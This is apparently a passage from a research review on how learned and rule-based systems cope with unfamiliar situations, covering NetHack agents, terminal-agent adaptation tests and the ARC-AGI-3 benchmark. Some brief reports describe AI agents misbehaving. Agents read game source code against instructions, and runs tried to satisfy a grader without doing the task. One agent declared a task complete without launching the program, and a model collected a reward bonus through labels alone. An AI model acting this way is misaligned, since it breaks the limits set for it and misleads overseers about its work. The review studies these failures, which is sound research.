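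(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Several models answered "switch", the solution to the original problem.

The 20% drop may overestimate how much the models depend on familiar wording, because the disguised stories are also longer and harder to follow, so a general procedure might fail on them too. But Avena and colleagues report that some stronger models recognised the source of a disguised problem, which would make the drop an underestimate. The sample is also small, with each of the 20 counterintuitive problems counting for five percentage points. The results are still hard to explain if wording makes no difference.

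*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) poses the same 80 problems in mainstream programming languages and in five obscure ones, which are between 340 and more than 60,000 times rarer than Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. Models solved all 80 in the mainstream languages, but the best score in the obscure ones was 11.2%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points. In the rarest languages, most failed programs did not compile, while in the less rare ones most contained logic errors.

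These languages are hard to use as well as unfamiliar, so the gap reflects both. Brainfuck, one of the five, has only eight commands and no named variables, and a person who writes excellent Python might do badly in it. A fairer test would use a new language that works exactly like Python but has different keywords and symbols.

Outsiders also cannot check what commercial models were trained on, whereas researchers who train small transformers choose every example. In the taxi experiments, only the model trained on random walks formed a largely accurate internal map. Similar transformers can therefore learn something close to a general procedure or fail to, depending on their training examples. The experiments show that learning to predict the next item can produce more than a store of familiar routes, but they do not establish that a model trained on most of the public internet resembles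 either kind of transformer.

### Sudden and gradual decline

Learned models are often said to decline gradually, whereas rules break suddenly. Lohn's tests on damaged photographs support the claim about learned models, since accuracy mostly fell smoothly as the damage increased. The results also depended on the kind of damage. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering about the same area, and the Inception network did fairly well on noisy pictures but poorly on brightened and darkened ones.

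A smooth decline in average accuracy can also hide sudden failures on individual inputs. A classifier's label for a photograph is either right or wrong, so as blur increases, the label changes abruptly at some point. Average accuracy falls smoothly because that point differs between photographs. A fixed rule can produce the same pattern. If a robot's rule is to drive through every puddle, but it stalls in water deeper than ten centimetres, its failure rate across a city rises gradually as a storm deepens the puddles, even though each crossing either succeeds or fails.

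Learned models can also fail after changes too small for a person to see. Beery shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels correctly with 91% confidence, and explains how to alter it so that the classifier gives a completely different label. A program calculates how each pixel affects the loss and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It repeats this process, capping how much any one pixel can change.

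A linear model helps explain why deliberate changes to an image do more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, all the weights have size w, and each pixel value changes by ε. If every change pushes the score the same way, the score moves by nwε. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about √n·wε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so deliberate changes move the score about 388 times as far. Deep networks are not linear, but a similar effect may explain why a network's accuracy can fall gradually under random noise and abruptly under deliberate changes.

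Lohn argues that snow, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to fool a classifier, so a classifier that an attacker can fool is not necessarily brittle in ordinary use. But learned models can also fail suddenly without an attacker, as they did when the coin was moved in CoinRun and after a single detour in the taxi experiments.

Rules do not always break suddenly either. The CartPole controller used fixed values for gravity and pole length but tolerated large changes in both. Whether a system declines suddenly seems to depend more on whether the change can vary by degree and affects something the system relies on than on whether people wrote the rules or a program fitted the parameters. Learned models may still have an advantage when damage removes only some features, because they can combine many weak clues, whereas a rule with one condition has no other information to use.

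A model whose accuracy declines only gradually on unfamiliar inputs may still be too inaccurate to begin with. Lohn calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even a lenient aviation standard of one failure in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers of the time were right on their first guess less than 90% of the time.

### What broader data, scale and reasoning have improved

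D'Amour and colleagues compared their standard classifier with a larger one that had first learned from about 300 million images. Both then trained on the same labelled photographs.

| Test photographs | Standard classifier | Larger classifier with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 52.0% |

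The gains were much larger on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones. The comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of data, and both designs date from 2019 or earlier, so the figures do not show how well current designs perform. Underspecification also remained. The standard deviation between copies of the larger classifier was 1.9 percentage points on low-contrast pictures, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

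Scale has not removed language models' dependence on familiar material either, judging by their results on the disguised paradoxes and the obscure programming languages. Newer models may do better on both, particularly if developers train them on similar problems, but the higher scores would then come partly from training data that covers more cases.

In the tests by Avena and colleagues, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, made little difference on standard exercises, where most scores were already close to the maximum. It helped considerably more on the counterintuitive problems, except with Mistral Large 3. Writing out the steps can keep a model from giving an answer that merely looks familiar.

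It gave no clear protection against bad advice. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each problem as the user's opinion, and scores fell by 11% on average. Scores fell by 7% when they also gave a faulty argument they had written. When they used a wrong solution from another language model, scores fell by 34% and every configuration lost accuracy.

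## Hand-written and learned players compared on the same games

A hand-written program and a learned model are easiest to compare when both face the same unfamiliar situations, and games can supply any number of these. Researchers have often used NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon of more than 50 levels, finds an amulet and carries it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so memorising a map does not help. Death is final, so one mistake can end a game that has lasted tens of thousands of moves. There are also hundreds of kinds of monster and object, and they interact. A monster's corpse may be safe to eat only when fresh, and prayer can rescue a starving character only if the character has not prayed recently.

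All these dungeons are new combinations of parts defined in the game's code, and players have documented the rules in an extensive wiki. A programmer can therefore prepare for NetHack's rules without having seen the dungeon, an advantage the designer of a street robot lacks.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

In 2021, researchers held a competition at the game NetHack between hand-written programs, which they called symbolic, and programs that used neural networks. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions over 144 days. In the final phase, each evaluation covered 4,096 games, and the starting character rotated among strong fighters and weaker roles such as the Tourist. The organizers ranked programs by number of wins and then by median score. No program came close to winning a game,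 so the median score decided the order.

Hand-written programs took the first three places. The best of them had a median score nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. RAPH was a hybrid in which a trained network fought the monsters and hand-written rules handled most other tasks. *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, reports that hand-written programs scored more than four times as high as neural ones. The higher figure may come from leaving out hybrids.

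The winner's median score was about 5,300 points. NetHack players regard anything below 2,000 as a beginner's score, and winning human games average almost 7 million. The score was an imperfect measure of progress. Some programs deliberately stayed on the first levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. But characters that don't explore can easily run out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation.

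### How AutoAscend orders its strategies

The winning program, AutoAscend, repeatedly checks conditions and selects an action, much as MYCIN's generation of programs did. But it groups its actions into strategies, such as exploring a level or fighting, which can each last for many moves. Hand-written rules specify when one strategy may interrupt another. For example, fighting interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts the fight if the character is badly hurt.

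In a fight, the program chooses among 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or use a magic wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that wards off some monsters. It scores each action with a formula and takes the one with the highest score. For food, it follows three rules in order. It eats fresh, safe corpses until the character is full. If there are none and the character is hungry, it eats stored rations. If the character is fainting from hunger, it prays, as long as at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer.

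The program also records every level it has visited, including the age of corpses and the location of shops. Its formulas for combat damage come from the game's code and the wiki. It even has instructions for a character that falls into a closed vault, where a guard appears and demands its gold. The program drops the gold and follows the guard out.

These rules apply to kinds of things, such as corpses and guards, rather than to particular dungeons, so they work wherever the generator puts those things. AutoAscend can therefore play in dungeons its developers never saw, as long as those dungeons contain things the rules cover.

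### Neural networks trained on AutoAscend's games

Piterbarg and colleagues suspected that neural programs did so much worse because they lacked AutoAscend's division into strategies, its hand-written methods for interpreting the screen and its ways of correcting errors. To test this, they recorded about 110,000 of AutoAscend's games, more than three billion moves, and trained networks to predict its next move from the screen. For some networks, they added a label showing which strategy AutoAscend was following at each move. They also trained others with reinforcement learning in the game itself.

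| Player | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, imitation only | 658 | 403 |
| Basic network with strategy labels | 931 | 614 |
| Network with an added transformer | 1,318 | 914 |
| Basic network with strategy labels and practice | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 |

The strategy labels raised the basic network's mean score by about 40%, and enlarging the network's final stage without them did not have this effect. But the labels lowered the score of the network with a transformer, which already fitted the training data closely. Mean scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of training games rose to 100,000, so more data seemed unlikely to close the gap. A transformer network with twice as many parameters did worse than the smaller one.

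Like the taxi models trained on shortest paths, a network that imitates AutoAscend may have had no training examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Practice exposes a network to the results of its mistakes, which probably helps explain why practice raised the mean score of the basic network with strategy labels from 931 to 1,551. However, practice made almost no difference to the network with a transformer.

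Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor, and the largest had fewer than 100 million parameters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitating a hand-written program is hard with small models and little compute, but we can infer little from it about what much larger models can learn.

### Language models with ready-made skills

A language model can choose NetHack commands from a text description of the screen without any training on the game beyond what it has read. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models play better when they can use hand-written skills. Its library contains 78 skills, each a short program for a task such as exploring, fighting or picking up armour. The model chose among these skills in one version of the test and among single game commands, such as one step east, in another. The software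 kept the same map and inventory records in both versions.

The researchers measured the results with a progression score derived from human games. Let d be the deepest dungeon level a player reached and x the highest experience level. For each value, records of human games give the share of players who reached that point and went on to win. The score is the higher of the two shares:

progression = max(p_depth(d), p_experience(x)).

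OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 4.64% with skills and 1.78% with single commands, over 32 games each. These scores are the average rate at which human players win from the points GPT-5 reached, not GPT-5's own win rate. They can overstate the ability of a program that descends quickly, because humans who reach a deep level are usually equipped to survive there.

The skills also helped on other measures. With them, GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games, compared with 3% using single commands. Running the model cost $6.44 per game instead of about $50, because each decision could set off many moves. Across 14 language models, average progression was 0.69% with single commands, 1.98% with skills and 1.88% when the model could use both.

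These results are not directly comparable with AutoAscend's scores. GPT-5 always played a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles, and each game ended after at most 5,000 steps, while a typical AutoAscend game lasted more than 27,000 steps.

Access to single commands was useful when the library lacked a needed skill. In one game, GPT-5 fell into a vault and the guard demanded its gold, but the library had no skill for dropping gold. After several useless choices, including opening and closing unrelated menus, the model dropped all 650 gold pieces with single commands, followed the corridor out and returned to the exploration skill. AutoAscend could handle the same guard only because its programmers had anticipated that situation.

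Cupiał and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen. They also removed groups of skills and had another language model, Gemma-4-31B, play 64 games under each condition. Performance generally fell less when the model could still use single commands. Removing the exploration and navigation skills hurt most with or without single commands, so those commands only partly replaced a good routine for finding the stairs.

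### Language models with a searchable log

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's memory instead of its actions. It used coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs and read and save files. One version could keep whatever notes it chose. The other also had a log of every observation and action, which it could search with programs it wrote. Each agent played five games in a row from the same random seed, and its notes or log carried over from one game to the next.

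The main result is the highest progression score in each series of five games, averaged over all series. For GPT-5.6, this average was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, over ten series each. For Kimi K3, another language model, it was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it, over fifteen series each.

Best-of-five scores are higher than the average of all games, even if the player learns nothing. Suppose a player scores 40% in one game out of ten and 2% in the others. Its average score is 5.8%, but its best score in five games averages 17.6%, because it has about a 41% chance of scoring 40% at least once. The agents without a log also had five attempts, so this effect cannot by itself explain the log's advantage. In the first game of a series, when there were no earlier games to search, the log helped only modestly.

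The best single games scored higher still, at 25.7% for a first game with the log and 40.8% for any game in a series. The highest published score the researchers found for comparison was 20.6%, the best of five separate games by GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. None of these scores estimates how an agent would do in its next game.

Every game in a series started from the same seed, so some of what the agent recorded about the dungeon may have remained true in later games. The experiment therefore shows that a complete log helps an agent learn from earlier attempts at one dungeon, but not how much the log would help in a dungeon the agent had never entered.

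### Programs written by a language model

GPT-5 had to make a new decision every few moves, whereas *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) had language models write complete game-playing programs, which then played without them. In the paper's Gauntlet procedure, a coding agent receives a description of the game, a basic interface for reading its state and sending actions, and an empty file, but no example code. The agent writes a program, tries it in the game and revises it until it chooses to stop or reaches an undisclosed time limit. The researchers then test the finished program on games that were unavailable during development. They also save and score earlier versions.

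The researchers used three kinds of game. One was a dungeon game that they wrote and never published, so the models could not have read about it. The others were StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time, and an open-source version of Civilization, in which a player can win by conquering the other nations. The table shows the share of unseen games won by programs from two of the strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

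| Game and opponent | Programs by Fable 5 | Programs by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished dungeon game | 84.8% | 97.9% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" computer opponent | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest opponent, which cheats | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent at normal difficulty | 4.7% | 100% |

Results varied widely between sessions, which the averages don't show. Astra's three programs each played 16 games against the strongest StarCraft II opponent and won 16, 5 and 12 of them. In an easier version of Civilization, an agent using GPT-5.6 worked for about 190 hours and produced a program that won none of its 16 games, while two other sessions with the same model produced programs that won 12 and 16.

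The models needed to experiment to write good programs. When they had to write a program for the dungeon game in one attempt, the best model's programs won at most 27% of games on average. Access to the game raised the win rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. In 30 of 292 trials, the agent read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging this, but those trials did no better in the final test.

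In one Civilization session, the agent experimented to find out why five newly built groups of settlers had disappeared one after another. It first blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which did not help. It then found in the game's log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. The agent changed the program to build settlers only when there was surplus food, and in a repeat of the same game a new group survived. Even with this fix, the finished program won only 2 of 16 games.

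The program no longer changes after the session, and Huang and Xiao tested some programs in conditions the agent had not developed them for. Astra's best program for the strongest StarCraft II opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Its programs for the Elite opponent won at most one of six games against the harder Insane opponent. Developing against a harder opponent apparently produced a program that also worked against easier ones.

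Astra's Civilization programs won all their games against one opponent at normal difficulty. Under seven other conditions, they won 221 (74%) of the 300 games that reached a result. Another 36 games were undecided. The win rate would have been 66% if all of these had been losses and 76% if all had been wins. Most of the decline came from games with a second opponent. A program written for one enemy may have no rule for dividing its forces between two, but the win rates alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

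The agents also tended to test their programs on cases they had already used. In 65 of 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent ended itself, the final test included no new random seed. To see whether this mattered, the researchers paused some sessions and continued each as two copies, one with new test cases and one with the old ones. With Fable 5, the copy with new cases produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other models showed no clear benefit. One was usually already winning every game when paused, and the other often made little use of the tests. New test cases therefore seem to help when a program still has faults and the agent looks for them.

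### Fixed strategies under changed rules

A second opponent makes Civilization harder without changing its rules. The study by Kejriwal and colleagues, which made a straight beat a flush, did change the rules. It tested 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under 20 changes to the payoffs, and ten poker strategies under five rule changes. Some of the poker changes reordered the hands, and others swapped the players' private cards or restricted their betting. Every strategy played every other one before and after each change, and none could adapt.

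In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A strategy that always defects therefore beats one that always cooperates by 5 points to 0 in every round. If the experimenter swaps the 5 and the 0, the two strategies make the same moves, but the defector loses every round. Doubling all the payoffs would not change who wins. The changes in the study ranged from harmless rescalings like this to complete reversals of the payoff order.

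Kejriwal and colleagues measured a strategy's robustness by its average score against all the others after each change. They measured the impact of a change by how far it moved the scores of all n strategies on average:

impact = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ |A′(i, m) − A(i, m)|,

where A(i, m) is strategy i's score against strategy m before the change, A′(i, m) is its score afterwards, and the sum covers all pairs of different strategies. The two scores in a match always add up to 1, so the average over all strategies is always 0.5. A strategy can therefore appear robust because the change harmed its opponents more.

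Some well-known strategies for the prisoner's dilemma were surprisingly resilient to rule changes, while some poker strategies were vulnerable to seemingly minor ones. Certain changes also removed much of the difference between strong and weak players. Because all the strategies were fixed, the study shows how much a rule change can hurt a player that does not adapt, but not whether a learning player would have recovered.

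### Rules, knowledge, memory and actions

In all of these experiments, the players differed in more than whether people wrote their rules or a program fitted their parameters. The imitation experiment came closest to isolating that difference, since the networks learned from AutoAscend's own games, but their training budget was small. Domain knowledge also contributed much to AutoAscend's lead in 2021. Its developers could copy a damage formula into the program, whereas Hambro and colleagues note that nobody knew how best to give a reinforcement-learning agent the information in the wiki.

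Language models learn from text and probably know much of what the wiki contains, yet GPT-5 rarely got past the first levels when it had to choose single commands. The form of the available actions therefore has a large effect of its own. The skills don't completely isolate this effect, because they also contain knowledge of NetHack. The comparison with and without a log gives clearer evidence of the effect of memory, because the model and its available game commands stayed the same.

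Astra's programs weaken the case for a general comparison between rule-based and learned players. A learned model wrote them, but they play as fixed programs, and they can win almost every game under the conditions for which the model developed them. Players differ more clearly in whether they can still change their approach. GPT-5 had no skill for getting past the vault guard, but it found a way because it was still choosing the actions. A finished program can use only what its author provided, and a neural network with fixed parameters and no usable memory of the current game is similarly limited.

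## What language-model agents do when their assumptions fail

GPT-5 changed its approach with the vault guard, but agents do not always do this, even when they are free to. Developers also give language-model agents work on ordinary computers, where an update or a changed setting can break a method that worked the day before.

Such an agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called a harness, sends it an instruction and the current contents of a terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer. The model writes some reasoning and a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the history and prompts the model for the next command. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or reaches a limit on turns. A separate program, called the grader, then checks the result.

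An instruction to an agent usually specifies the result and leaves the method open. The agent tends to choose methods that work on most computers, and each method depends on unstated conditions, such as a text file using the usual encoding. The agent's success can depend on such a condition even if the agent never considered it.

In one test by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to start a server that would keep running in the background, which agents normally did with a standard command called nohup. The researchers added a script with the same name that ran in place of the real command and refused to start the server. Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini received the same error, "Operation not permitted". In one run, the agent read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. In the other, the agent kept trying commands that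 used nohup and never got the server running.

### How AGNI finds and breaks an assumption

The nohup test came from AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated procedure that starts from successful runs instead of a list of possible faults. GPT-5.5 first attempts each task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. The same model then compares the runs and lists the assumptions behind them, which concern what the agent can observe, which tools it can use, what it may do and how the environment responds. For each relevant category, the model proposes five changes that would make an assumption false. It builds the most promising ones into copies of the environment without changing the instruction or the grader's criteria.

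A change must then pass several checks. The reference solution to the original task must fail in the new environment, and an adapted solution must succeed. GPT-5.5 must also succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts. The model then reviews these attempts turn by turn. AGNI rejects the change if any successful run shows no sign of adapting to it, or if in any run the model tried to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

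The final test sets contain 345 pairs of original and changed tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution, so its results do not estimate how often an ordinary software update would stop an agent. It also leaves out the hardest changes, those that GPT-5.5 never overcame in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 built the tests, judged them and later took them, which may have biased the comparison with other models. The changes were still relevant to the other models, since between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks used the affected component, depending on the model and collection, and successful runs that avoided it were rare.

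### How far success falls

Singh and colleagues measured success under three conditions. P_base is the success rate on the original tasks and P_novel the rate on the changed ones. P_disc is the rate on the changed tasks when the instruction states exactly what has changed, without advice on how to respond. From these they calculated:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

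recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original Endless Terminals tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 32.6 percentage points. Telling the seven models about the change closed between 59.2% and 82.1% of each model's gap (the recovery fraction). GPT-5.4-mini must therefore have gained between 19.3 and 26.8 points, for a success rate between about 81% and 89%.

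On Endless Terminals, the models' average success rate was 84.1% before the changes and 53.4% after them. TB-Lite showed a similar drop, from 63.6% to 37.6%, while the average for Terminal-Bench 2 went down less, from 56.2% to 39.8%. The study reports the effect of telling agents about the change only for Endless Terminals, where it recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. The remaining loss suggests that some changed tasks were harder even for an agent that knew what to expect.

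The table gives the results on Endless Terminals. The last column shows the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variant of it, at least once.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) | Runs with a repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
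| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones.

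The gap in points can understate how much a weak model loses, because its score is low to begin with. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, a gap of 14.3 points, and lost about two-thirds of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini had a gap twice as large on the same tasks, 29.3 points, but lost less than two-fifths of its successes.

More reasoning before each command often helped. On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.5% at its low reasoning setting and 61.9% at its high one. Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting and scored about four points lower at its high one.

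### From noticing a change to acting on it

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes to Endless Terminals tasks about equally often. To compare the two agents, Singh and colleagues had a language model label each turn of each run. The labelling model marked a change as recognised if the agent explicitly treated some evidence of it as unexpected, as diagnosed if the agent identified the cause well enough to guide a fix, and as revised once the agent got past the obstacle with a different method.

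| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Nearly all the difference arose after recognition. When Grok-4.20 got past the obstacle, it completed the task in 64% of runs if it had diagnosed the cause first and in 20% if it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This correlation does not show that diagnosis caused the higher completion rates, since easier changes are probably also easier to diagnose. The comparison between the models is also uneven, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning.

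Some changes produced no error message. In a task to count errors and warnings in log files, the researchers stored the same text in a different encoding, which added a zero byte after each letter. The usual search command then returned counts of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the file's bytes, decoded the file and counted correctly. The generally stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious in one run, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent.

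An agent can also miss a change by stopping too early. In another task, a program compiled without errors but failed on launch because of a setting on the computer. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error and fixed the cause. In another run, it checked only that the file existed and declared the task complete. Launching the program would have exposed the problem, even though the agent had no particular reason to suspect that setting.

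### Training on changed environments

Training on ordinary tasks raised success rates but left a large adaptation gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with two methods, GRPO and ECHO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. In some of the GRPO experiments, they replaced half of the 8,000 training tasks with changed versions of the other half.

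| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with a label for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

None of the test tasks appeared in training. Including changed tasks in training nearly tripled GRPO's success on new changed tasks without lowering its success on ordinary ones. ECHO did almost as well without training on any changed tasks. This may be because learning to predict terminal output makes a model better at using output that differs from its prediction, though the study did not test this explanation.

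In the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The researchers then tried rewarding such behaviour directly, including with a small bonus for trying new fixes after a failed command and a "diagnose" or "revise" label. With this bonus, the model used one of these two labels within two commands of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed also rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The bonus depended on labels and command patterns, so the model could receive it even when its diagnosis was wrong.

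Including changed tasks in GRPO training raised success on new changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0% on TB-Lite, whose tasks came from a different source. Singh and colleagues also caution that they tested recovery from single, curated changes, so their results do not establish how agents cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. The seven models tested did not include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or any model from Anthropic or Google.

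### Games with undisclosed rules

The terminal agents began with methods that had usually worked. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives an agent much less to rely on. It consists of 135 small puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. Each game is shown on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

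ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that every person can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people. Let h_l be the median number of actions among the people who completed level l, and a_l the agent's number. The score for a completed level is

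S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²),

and an unfinished level scores 0. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum, and so do Fox and colleagues.) Later levels count for more. If an agent completes the first k of a game's n levels, its score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, Σ l·S_l) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The benchmark score averages the scores from all games and is not the percentage of games solved. In a game with six levels, an agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth scores 6/21, or 29%.

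When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, reports 62.7% for Astra in September. All these scores come from the standard harness.

It is unclear how much of this rise reflects a better general ability to learn unknown rules. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, according to The Decoder, which considers targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers those puzzles use, although the prompt had not supplied the code. Keeping the test games private prevents a developer from training on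 them, but not from training on many similar games.

### How earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but did not work out how to use it, similar to Grok-4.20's difficulty acting on what it had recognized. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never planned to turn the container first and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

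Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. It then used moves to test rules that did not apply. Guessing that a new game works like a familiar one can help at first, but only if the player drops the guess when its predictions fail.

Success could make a wrong assumption harder to abandon. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

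### Memory changes the score

OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the record of moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output.

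ARC Prize found a large effect for Astra too. The Provider Adapter, a harness with the same two kinds of memory, raised Astra's best score on private games from 62.7% on the standard harness to 99.9%. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning setting was "none". With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

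TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and argues that a generally intelligent system should manage with it. OpenAI replies that a test should use the same settings people use. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is convincing for predicting what a deployed agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, since a deployed agent normally keeps its memory. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, although it partly measures how well they write notes to themselves.

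Scores also depend on which games are used. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% came from private games, and it scored 13.3% on the public ones with the same harness. ARC Prize made the public games easier, and anyone who builds a harness can study them first. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also describes a harness whose designers had worked with only three public games. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

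### Agents that write a program of the game

After a few moves in a game, some agents write their assumptions about it as a function that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board. The agent then tests the function on every recorded move. If a predicted board differs from the recorded one, some rule in the function is wrong, and the difference helps the agent find it. Once the predictions match, the agent can use the function to search for a sequence of moves that completes the level.

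With this procedure, a false assumption shows up as a wrong prediction, often before the agent has wasted many moves. The procedure also suits the scoring formula, which counts only moves in the real game, so the agent can try thousands of moves in its own program without affecting its score. But a program that reproduces every recorded board may still be wrong about a switch that the agent has never touched.

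Fox and colleagues' searchable log, which helped agents in NetHack, provides the records for such checks. With the log, a GPT-5.5 coding agent averaged 41.2% on the public games, compared with 24.0% without it. Much of the benefit came from analysing the log with code. An agent that could only read files scored 23.1%, one that could also search them for text scored 27.2%, and one that could also run Python programs scored 38.3%.

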